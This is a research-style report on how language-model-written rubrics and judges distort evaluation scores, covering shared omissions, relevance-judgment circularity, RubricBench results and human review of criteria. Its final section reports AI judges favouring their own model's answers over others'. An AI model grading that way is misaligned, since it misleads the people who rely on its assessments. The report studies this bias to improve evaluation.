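An overlap between the author of the criteria and the judge doesn't by itself favour any candidate. If one model writes the criteria and applies them to answers from unrelated models, its gaps and misreadings affect every candidate. For example, if a criterion states the wrong dose, every candidate that gives the right dose loses points. This makes the grading worse, but a candidate gains from it only if it shares the grader's mistake.

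*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested this overlap on generated images by measuring how often a judge, always Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human preferences. It matched them 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics by the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with rubrics by GPT-5, and 79.2% with its own rubrics. Using the same model to write the rubrics and judge the images did not visibly reduce agreement and may have raised it slightly, perhaps because a model is more likely to interpret a rubric as intended when it wrote the rubric itself.

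### Correct verdicts and a wrong ranking

Suppose a good answer to a question needs ten equally important points. A model writes a rubric that lists only points 1 to 7 because the other three are missing from its knowledge. It then answers the question itself and covers the same seven points. A rival's answer misses points 6 and 7 but covers the other eight.

| Answer | Points covered | Rubric score | True coverage |
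|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric author's own | 1–7 | 7/7 = 100% | 70% |
| Rival's | 1–5 and 8–10 | 5/7 = 71% | 80% |

The better answer scores 29 percentage points lower, although every verdict is correct. A more careful judge or a human judge would give the same scores, because the fault is in the list of criteria.

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Let q be the share of the needed points that the rubric lists. Let a be the share of the listed points that a candidate covers, and b the share of the omitted points that it covers. The candidate scores a, but its true coverage is qa + (1 − q)b, so

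score − true coverage = (1 − q)(a − b)

For the author's answer this is 0.3 × (1 − 0), or 30 points too high. For the rival it is 0.3 × (0.71 − 1), or about 9 points too low.

An incomplete rubric therefore distorts a candidate's score only if the candidate does better or worse on the listed points than on the omitted ones. A model unrelated to the author may do about equally well on both. Its score will then be roughly right on average, though less precise because there are fewer criteria. Under the formula, scores can also be wrong while the ranking is right. A third answer covering only points 1 to 6 would score 86%, far above its true 60%, but would still correctly rank below the author's answer.

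Shared omissions of this kind may partly explain why, in the DoGMaTiQ tests, Llama-based systems did so well on Llama's nuggets.

### Where the concern comes from

Researchers who test search engines raised this problem before model-written rubrics were common. They grade a search engine using relevance judgments, which record whether each document helps with a given query. People traditionally made these judgments, but in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) tried GPT-3.5 on 63 sets of results from a TREC track. GPT-3.5 cost about one cent per judgment, compared with 25 cents for people on a similar task. The set of results that ranked first under the human judgments also ranked first under GPT-3.5's.

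They still listed several reasons not to rely on it, including circularity. A model that can judge relevance can also rank search results. If the same model did both, its score would be too high and possibly perfect. Systems that work very differently might lose marks for the difference. Their example was BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, goes further and argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since both predict which documents are relevant. Relevance judgments are one set of predictions researchers have agreed to treat as the truth, and no system can score higher than the predictor that made them. If a model judges 80 of 100 documents correctly, a perfect system would agree with it on those 80 and score 80%, while a copy of the model would score 100%.

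Soboroff and two colleagues saw a version of this in a 2001 experiment. They pooled the documents that many search engines had returned and labelled a random sample as relevant. With these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random sample tended to include documents that many systems had found, so the experiment measured popularity. The best systems stand out by finding documents that others miss, and points 8 to 10 in the example are like those documents.

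The claim applies less well to rubrics. Judging a document and ranking it are almost the same task, but checking whether an answer mentions a drug interaction is much easier than thinking of the interaction while writing the answer. Checking and writing an answer become more alike if the candidate can guess the criteria.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of 14 recurring problems with using language models as evaluators, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call criteria of this sort "predictable secrets". They suggest measuring the problem by having a model guess the hidden criteria, grading with the guesses, and seeing how much the ranking changes. A correct guess can reflect good judgment, such as predicting that an answer about a blocked airway should mention an ambulance. Guessable criteria become a problem when the candidate can satisfy them without giving the help they were meant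 to measure.

Dietz and colleagues define circularity more narrowly than this report does. They use the term to mean that the evaluator's output has influenced how developers design or train the system.

They treat a judge's preference for text from its own model as a separate problem. To show why the narrow kind of circularity makes a test invalid, they imagine a test in which BM25's top ten results define relevance. BM25 would score perfectly, and nobody would accept the result. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, had already simulated this circularity with TREC data. Agreement with human judges fell when every system used the evaluator to reorder its results.

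In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that the failure does not depend on the model's quality, and compares it to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. Dietz is right about the cause, but the model's quality affects the size of the error. By the formula above, a rubric that lists 95% of what matters can raise a score by at most 5 points.

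### Testing the argument

The case against letting a model write the rubric for its own answers has three steps:

1. An author and a candidate with the same knowledge will omit the same points.
2. A point missing from the rubric can't cost the candidate any marks.
3. The candidate's score therefore overstates its quality.

There is good evidence that different models make the same errors, but less evidence that they make the same omissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, pairs from the same developer agreed more often,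 by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also converge on them. A multiple-choice question also presents the issue to the model, whereas a rubric author has to notice it. A closer test would be to have a model write both a rubric and an answer for the same question, then compare each with an expert's list of points. If the model's answer missed the points missing from its rubric more often than other models' answers did, the first step would hold.

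Using a model from another company to write the criteria should reduce shared errors, but won't remove them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. By the earlier formula for overlapping criteria, ten judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

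One reply to the argument is that writing a criterion can be easier than meeting it. If the author in the example had listed all ten points but covered only seven in its answer, it would have received the correct score, 70%. HealthBench, for example, includes human-written answers that fall short of the benchmark's own criteria.

A rubric's author can even write criteria that cover facts it doesn't know. It can require an answer to "identify any dangerous interaction with the user's other medicines" without knowing of one. But the judge then has to know whether the answer identified the right interaction. If the judge is the same model, its missing knowledge affects the verdict instead of the rubric. And no author can write even a general criterion about a kind of problem it has never considered. Given how much the model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* left out, this reply reduces the problem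 but doesn't eliminate it.

The second step, that an answer can't lose marks over points omitted from the rubric, is true by definition when the score is a sum over listed criteria. It can fail when the judge reads the whole answer and gives one mark, as in implicit aggregation, or when the rubric has a broad criterion such as "contains no unsafe advice". A knowledgeable judge could then take off marks for something the author never listed. If the rubric penalises length or straying from the topic, the rival could even lose marks for covering the omitted points 8 to 10.

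The first two steps don't imply the conclusion for every candidate, because the score is too high only if a is greater than b. Kim and colleagues show both outcomes in a simple setting, using one model as the judge and its answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, because the key counted the mistakes they shared with the judge as correct. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge was mistaken. If a developer's new model is more accurate than the model that wrote the rubric, the scores may therefore understate its improvement.

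The other main reply is that an outside reference can supply what the author lacks. Soboroff accepts that an evaluator may give a useful measurement if it has more knowledge than the systems it grades, such as human judgments on the same topics. Faggioli and colleagues were not fully satisfied with this reply, or with the reply that the judging model would be too expensive to run as a search engine. A developer could still use an expensive model on just the last few documents. If people supply the extra knowledge, people are still essential, and if software collects it, the candidate could collect it too.

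That last objection is weaker for rubrics. A candidate that finds the right guideline and follows it has given a better answer and should score higher. But the guideline may still be wrong or incomplete. In the ten-point example, suppose the author finds a guideline containing points 8 and 9 and adds both to the rubric. The two answers now tie at 7/9, or 78%. The rival wins only if the guideline also contains point 10, so a partial reference can greatly reduce the error without producing the right ranking.

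### Similar problems with different causes

Test-set leakage occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers in training. The model then scores too high because it remembers the material, even if the rubric is complete and independent. Writing new questions fixes leakage but not circularity, since an author can omit the same points from a rubric for a question no model has seen. Clarke and Dietz used TREC data from a new collection with new queries, and the circular effect still appeared.

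A judge's leniency raises every candidate's marks and doesn't favour candidates for resembling the judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had seven models grade university-level proofs from five models. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave near-perfect scores throughout, including an average of 0.95 for Gemini 3.0 Pro even under a rubric that penalised methods too advanced for the course. Such leniency makes scores misleading as absolute measures and can hide differences between strong candidates whose scores are all near the maximum.

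Graders can also be consistent without measuring the right thing. A judge that always prefers longer answers will give much the same scores every time, whoever wrote the answers. Circular grading can look reliable for a similar reason. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) discusses simulated surveys in which a model answers a question in words, then converts its own answer to a rating from 1 to 5. The ratings look reliable because the same biases affect both steps, but their consistency is little evidence of how real people would respond. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more data doesn't remove biases of this kind, because they belong to the measuring instrument.

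### An experiment to separate the overlaps

To find out how much each overlap matters, researchers would need to vary the author, the judge and the candidate independently. Suppose six models each write a rubric for every question and each answer every question. Each model then judges all six answers with all six rubrics, which gives 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, scores per question. Separately, experts grade the answers without seeing the rubrics or knowing who wrote what. Subtracting the expert grade from each score, on the same scale, leaves an error, which the researchers would model as

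error = author effect + judge effect + candidate effect + w·AJ + x·AC + y·JC + z·AJC

AJ is 1 if the author and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise. AC and JC do the same for the other two pairs, and AJC is 1 only when one model has all three roles. The judge effect measures how lenient a judge is in general, and the author effect measures how easy a model's rubrics are. The candidate effect is needed because graders may misjudge a model's answers no matter which model is grading. *Silencer* (2025), a study of models that write benchmarks, found that some models did worse than they should on model-written tests in general. The other terms measure the effects of overlapping roles, and z measures any additional effect of one model having all three roles, beyond the effects of the separate pairs.

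Results in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) show how the subtraction works for one pair of roles. GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, a difference of −0.012. This difference alone doesn't show whether Luna graded its own answers too harshly or Sonnet's answers were better. Sonnet judges gave the same two sets 0.861 and 0.864, a difference of −0.003. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves −0.009, so there was no sign that either model favoured its own answers. The paper notes that with one model per family, it can't separate self-preference from other traits of the particular models. The full experiment should therefore include at least two models from each family.

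Expert grades are essential because comparing models can't reveal an omission that all of them share. If all six authors left out points 8 to 10, switching authors would make no difference, and x could be zero even though every rubric was incomplete. The experts would not be the main cost of a larger design, since with 200 questions they would grade only 1,200 answers, while the models would produce 43,200 scores. To study candidates built with the grader's tools, researchers could also compare two versions of the same system, one developed with the rubric or judge and one without.

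No published study appears to have done all of this for rubrics. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had each of eight judges grade all eight candidates and found that every judge favoured its own model's answers. However, it used one fixed set of criteria and compared the judges with one another, not with experts.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It gave three models all three roles, though the models wrote test texts and not rubrics. Each model wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, all three translated them into English, and a grader ranked the translations. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked, out of three, on its own test than on the other models' tests.

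| Roles shared with the candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts; a separate program graded | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models were more biased when they also acted as judges. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but it is less certain that adding the other role to judging increases bias. When the models only judged, using texts that people had written, their biases were 0.30, 0.44 and 0.30, so GPT-4.1 was more biased as a judge alone than in both roles.

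A model can also unintentionally avoid its own weaknesses when it writes test material. Models that wrote a reference translation along with each source text tended to produce texts that were easier for them to translate. Gemini's error score on Bemba, for example, fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A model that drafts an answer before writing a rubric might similarly choose criteria it can already meet.

These effects may be smaller in widely used languages. On chat prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias. But GPT-4.1's bias was about 0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its 0.22 in Bemba. These comparisons also used the other models' rankings as the standard, so they would not reveal an error common to all three models.

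*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) did compare GPT-4's relevance judgments with human ones. The study used 82 search queries, each written by a person, GPT-4 or T5, an older Google model. The systems being graded used GPT, T5, both or neither. On NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top, using GPT-4 as the judge raised scores in general by an estimated 0.207. The extra gain for GPT-based systems was only 0.018, which could be chance. On another measure, MAP, the general increase was 0.069 and the extra gain was 0.032, which is unlikely to be chance. Leniency was the larger effect on both measures, but MAP also showed some sign of favouritism towards GPT-based systems.

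Rahmani and colleagues' statistical model had no term for GPT-based systems answering queries that GPT-4 wrote, the overlap closest to a model being graded with a rubric it wrote. They concluded from plots of the results that GPT-based systems had an advantage on those queries. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same TREC track, had found no clear evidence of this. Adding the term would give an estimate of any advantage with a margin of error, though probably a wide one, since GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the queries.

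## What generated criteria leave out, and what people can add

In the ten-point example, the rubric author's answer scored too high because it left out the same three points as the rubric. *RubricBench*, published in March 2026, gives an idea of how much generated rubrics leave out in practice. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference between the two and a human-written rubric for the question.

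### Human and generated rubrics on the same questions

The pairs come from existing collections of human preferences and cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways: the question had several requirements, some unstated; the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident; or a set of judge models found at least two reasoning errors.

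Two annotators separately wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but would obviously want, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Seven models then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written from the question alone, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often they agreed with the human preference.

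| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Human minus own | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

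The human rubrics beat the generated ones by about 26 points on average. Apart from DeepSeek, the models gained only 2 to 7 points from writing a rubric.

Extra computation did not help. When GPT-4o mini used 32 generated rubrics per question instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics changed the results by a point or less. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

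Two people also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, so it did better with human rubrics than the people did with generated ones. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the generated rubrics misled them or merely failed to help.

A judge can make mistakes even with a good rubric. One human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

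### What the generated rubrics missed

*RubricBench* also compares the criteria themselves. Recall is the share of human criteria that match at least one generated criterion. The hallucination rate is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion. Structural F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − hallucination rate) ÷ (recall + 1 − hallucination rate)

Suppose people wrote five criteria and a model wrote twelve, and three of the twelve match two of the five. Recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and the hallucination rate is 9/12, or 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 0.40 × 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.31, which is typical of the five methods the researchers tested:

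| Method | Recall | Hallucination rate | Structural F1 | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics (prompt only) | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3 | 13.2 |
| RocketEval | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3 | 4.4 |
| TICK | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 | 6.3 |

The generated rubrics missed 46% to 74% of the human criteria. CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from general criteria that people chose.

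"Hallucination" is a harsh name for the other measure, because a generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 18% of generated criteria and 10% of human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria were therefore probably relevant to the question, but not among the few things that people thought essential.

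Many of the serious omissions concern how to handle questions with no straightforward answer. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric only checks the arithmetic at whatever rate the answer assumes, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. A single deposit of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3%, but to about 689,000 at 6%.

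The human rubric for this question also penalises any calculation based on a guessed rate. That is debatable, since many users would like to see an example at a clearly stated rate along with the question. Part of the gap between human and generated rubrics comes from preferences like this one, which other people might not share.

In another case, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric requires the answer to explain that covering all cases is unrealistic and to specify which ones the code handles. The generated rubric requires the code to handle every case and to use particular libraries that the user never mentioned. It favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that acknowledged its limits.

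The gap was largest on the roughly 80 pairs about safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% with the human ones. When a user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's headless body, the generated rubric required vivid sensory detail, while the human rubric required a refusal.

### Why training results look better

These pairs probably exaggerate the gap for ordinary grading. The researchers selected many of them because the worse answer had features that tend to mislead model judges, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. A model that favors length or formatting may write criteria that reward them too. The researchers didn't target human weaknesses in the same way, and the human rubrics would look worse on pairs that people tend to get wrong. On the three other benchmarks in the Support Vector Rubrics tests, a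 judge without a rubric was already right 87% of the time, so no rubric could have added 26 points.

The comparison also slightly favours people because each human rubric went through two annotators and a reviewer. The models' refinement rounds did not make up for this, but they gave the models no new information.

A reference answer can reveal a requirement that the question leaves unstated. If the reference for the savings question asked for the interest rate, a model could easily turn that into a criterion. This helps explain why Gunjal and colleagues could train a model about as well with generated rubrics as with physicians' rubrics once the model writing the rubrics had reference answers.

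References can't fully explain this, though, because the generated rubrics were only about 3 points behind the physicians' even without them. Gaps in a rubric also matter less in training. The judge compares many answers from the same small model, and most of these differ in ordinary ways, such as whether they include a warning. A rubric with half the important requirements still rewards answers for meeting that half. RubricBench focuses on cases where the usual signs of quality favor the wrong answer, so one missing criterion can reverse the verdict. A developer could therefore get good training results from rubrics that are too weak to choose between two polished answers.

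### Whether models apply their own criteria reliably

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models apply criteria more consistently when they have written the criteria themselves. In its procedure, GER-Eval, five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote criteria for four collections of texts and scored the texts. The criteria are broad qualities, such as coherence or relevance, that a judge scores on a scale for every text in a collection.

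Between 59% and 94% of a model's distinct criteria matched a human one, depending on the model and the prompt. This overlap is much higher than in RubricBench, presumably because a general quality like "relevance" is easier to think of than a specific omission like the missing interest rate.

To test consistency, Siro and colleagues had each model score the texts twice, once from the criteria alone and once with some scored examples added to the prompt. They also compared the models' scores with human scores. The table averages the correlations over the five models.

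| Texts | Two scorings, model's own criteria | Two scorings, human criteria | Model and human scores, human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual dialogue | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Replies to instructions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

(The last column is for scoring without examples.)

Averaged over all four collections, the two scorings had a correlation of 0.71 when the models used their own criteria and 0.76 when they used the human criteria. These figures don't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones. The models also agreed with themselves much more than with people, and on biomedical summaries their scores were almost unrelated to the human scores.

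Criteria also transferred poorly from one model to another when they depended on specialist knowledge. Models largely agreed when they scored dialogue using Llama's criteria, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 means identical scores) of 0.73 to 0.81. On biomedical summaries, no criterion from Llama or GPT-4o got above 0.20, and the figures for "accuracy" were 0.07 and 0.16. Some of the disagreement may be because the summaries were similar in quality, which makes any ranking unstable. The models in this study are also fairly old, and newer ones may know more biomedicine. Still, the result is a good reason to use specific criteria, which don't require the judge to know which facts are right.

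### Whether a second model would catch the omissions

If one model misses a requirement, a developer could ask a model from another company to write or extend the rubric. This helps only if the two models miss different things, and the multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues already gave some reason to doubt that they do.

Another of their experiments is closer to grading. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the résumé-job pairs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. For models from the same company, the correlation was only 0.02 higher, a difference that could be chance. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Even so, using models from different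 companies did little to make the errors more independent.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. They also describe a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

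*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern among judges when it compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of commercial judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training data could explain this. Another explanation could be that human graders follow conventions missing from the rubric, while automatic judges apply the rubric literally. In that case, writing those conventions into the rubric would help more than adding another judge.

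Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples before combining several judges. The best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

None of this measures whether models leave out the same criteria, but RubricBench's data could be used to check. Suppose two models each miss half of the human criteria. If their omissions were independent, a combined rubric would cover about three-quarters of the criteria. If they missed the same ones, it would still cover only half. A fair comparison would also adjust for difficulty, because some requirements are easy for any author to overlook.

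### Using expert writing to correct a rubric

Researchers at Meta instead drew corrections from existing expert work. They described the study in a September 2026 blog post and in a longer paper that October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as writers and judges. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When GPT-5.6 produced the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

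The main fault of those rubrics was that they included too many requirements. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, which rewarded models for summarizing the whole paper in each section. The original sections lost points for omitting details that their authors had deliberately left for other parts of the paper. Adding more criteria would have made this problem worse.

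To fix the problem, the Meta team revised the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, followed the current instructions to write rubrics and used them to score expert and model-written sections.
2. A second model, Kimi K2.6, received the instructions, the average gap between the two sets of scores, and the cases where the expert's section had lost.
3. Kimi rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in the experts' favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit stopped it from simply adding requirements.

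The process ran for seven rounds on sections from eight papers, with five more papers set aside to check the results. By the fourth round, the experts' sections also scored higher than the model's on those five papers. Over the seven rounds, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria reward a section for keeping to its purpose, choosing what to include and being concise.

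The criteria are sensible, but the method assumes that the expert's section is always better. It doesn't require anyone to check this for each pair, and an expert's published introduction can be bad. The gap would also widen if the rubric penalised a harmless habit that is common in model-written text. The instruction to avoid superficial differences guards against this only if Kimi can recognise them.

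The correction depended on which model looked for the criteria and which model judged, as well as on the expert writing. When Muse Spark replaced Kimi, it struggled to find criteria that favoured the experts over its own writing, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi managed to. This fits the idea that a model overlooks its own faults, though Muse Spark may simply be worse at the task. Even with the corrected rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as judge still ranked model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human ones.

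The team then trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on the corrected rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 scored the model's writing before and after training, on a scale where the human text scores 10. Paper sections improved from 8.1 to 9.6 and stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but Wikipedia sections improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's own 8.9. The scoring rubrics came from the same method as the training rubrics, so they may favour the trained model, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

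Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the blog post, points out that the evidence for the announcement by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)" included only 38 human judgments. The researchers made these judgments without knowing which model had written what. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections from their own papers and 19 of 20 comparisons of stories.

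Those results are too lopsided to be chance, so the training very probably improved the writing, at least to the researchers' taste. But both versions in each comparison came from a model. The study didn't have people compare the expert originals with the models' replacements. That comparison would be easy to add and would show how often the original judges were wrong.

### Reviewing drafts and the rubber-stamp effect

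The most convenient way to involve people directly is to have them review a rubric that a model drafted. Editing GPT-4o's drafts saved NIST's assessors more than half their time. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review Rubricon's rubrics.

A reviewer who sees the machine's proposal before forming an opinion tends to accept it, even when it is wrong. Dietz calls this danger the rubber-stamp effect. Time pressure makes it worse. If developers then use the approved rubrics to train or calibrate a judge, the reviewers' oversights carry over into the judge.

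Reviewing is also a poor way to find missing criteria, the main weakness of generated rubrics. A reviewer can see an unnecessary criterion and delete it, but has to think of a missing one unprompted. A tidy list of 15 criteria may well make the rubric look complete.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how careful the reviewers were. PhysAssistBench's annotators revised only 8% of its criteria, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were too trusting. Developers could test how careful reviewers are by deleting an important criterion from some drafts, adding a wrong one to others, and counting how many of these changes the reviewers notice.

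People avoid this anchoring if they write their criteria before seeing any proposal, as RubricBench's annotators did. This is expensive, and experts working alone also get tired, forget things and apply different standards from one day to the next. As a compromise, an expert could write the two or three most important requirements first, then look at the model's draft and combine the two. The result with two randomly chosen human criteria suggests that even a short list could help a great deal. However, those criteria remained after two annotators' work was merged, so one expert's hurried notes might not do as well.

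### Choosing nuggets and criteria drift

Dietz proposes dividing the work differently in a prototype from June 2026. People decide which information matters, and a model checks which answers contain it. An expert reads answers from several systems, shown in random order without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or types notes. In Dietz's example, a report on Mexico's avocado industry mentions criminal groups, and the expert writes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

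A model then rewrites the note as a question. In this example, the question is how global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico. The expert can edit the question and see which answers the model would match to it, with supporting quotations. A question that is too specific may match no answers, while one that is too general will give every good system credit, so the nugget won't distinguish between them. The model may change the wording but can't add its own nuggets.

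Pradeep and colleagues found higher agreement when people supplied the nuggets, which is some evidence for this arrangement. But Dietz reports no user study of the prototype, so it is unclear how much time it saves or whether experts using it produce better criteria.

It also has two weaknesses. Reading the systems' answers makes it easier to recognise good information, but if every system leaves out the same point, the expert has nothing to highlight and must think of the point and add it as a note. In the last step, the expert compares the final ranking with their own impression of the systems and can adjust the nuggets' weights. This could expose a bad nugget, but the expert could also keep adjusting until the ranking looks as expected. It would be safer to settle the nuggets and weights on one set of questions and report the ranking on another.

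People's criteria also change as they read. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that lets users develop evaluation criteria with a language model. According to Siro and colleagues, users often came up with criteria only after seeing what the models produced. For example, someone grading customer service replies might not think to forbid invented refund policies until they see one in a reply.

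Dietz treats drift mainly as a source of unreliable labels, because an annotator may grade the first answers by one standard and the last by another. This is a serious problem when people grade every answer by hand, but it matters less when they write criteria for a model to apply, since the model can regrade all the answers whenever the criteria change. Drift can even improve the criteria, if the later ones cover real mistakes that nobody had foreseen.

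The harder problem is that criteria experts write after reading the answers may fit those answers too closely. An expert who has read an impressive answer may turn its choices into requirements, much as a model does with a reference answer. RubricBench prevents this by not letting experts see the answers, but then they can't learn from them. Developers could get most of both benefits by showing experts answers from systems that aren't being tested.

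*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, offers a measure of what people notice only after reading. Its rubrics were written before the scientists had seen any AI-written papers. Each scientist then read three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and criticised them under three questions. Only 41 of the 247 criticisms came under the question the rubrics were designed to measure, whether the paper met its follow-up direction. The rest came under the other two, one of which was about scientific quality and impact. Even a rubric that perfectly predicted the experts' answers to its own question would therefore leave out most of their criticisms.

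## When a judge favours its own answers

Even a complete rubric can produce a misleading score if the judge applies it more generously to some answers than to others. The best-known example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers more than those of unrelated models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's high score for its own answer may instead reflect a good answer or leniency towards all models.

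Ansari and colleagues rule out the first explanation by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. The measure of bias is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank its own model gave it. The table shows four of the eight judges. The figures in the two middle columns are derived from the paper's win rates and average ranks.

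| Judge | Comparisons its own answer won | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Opus almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked Opus highest overall, so most of those first places were probably deserved. Qwen rarely preferred its own answers but still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

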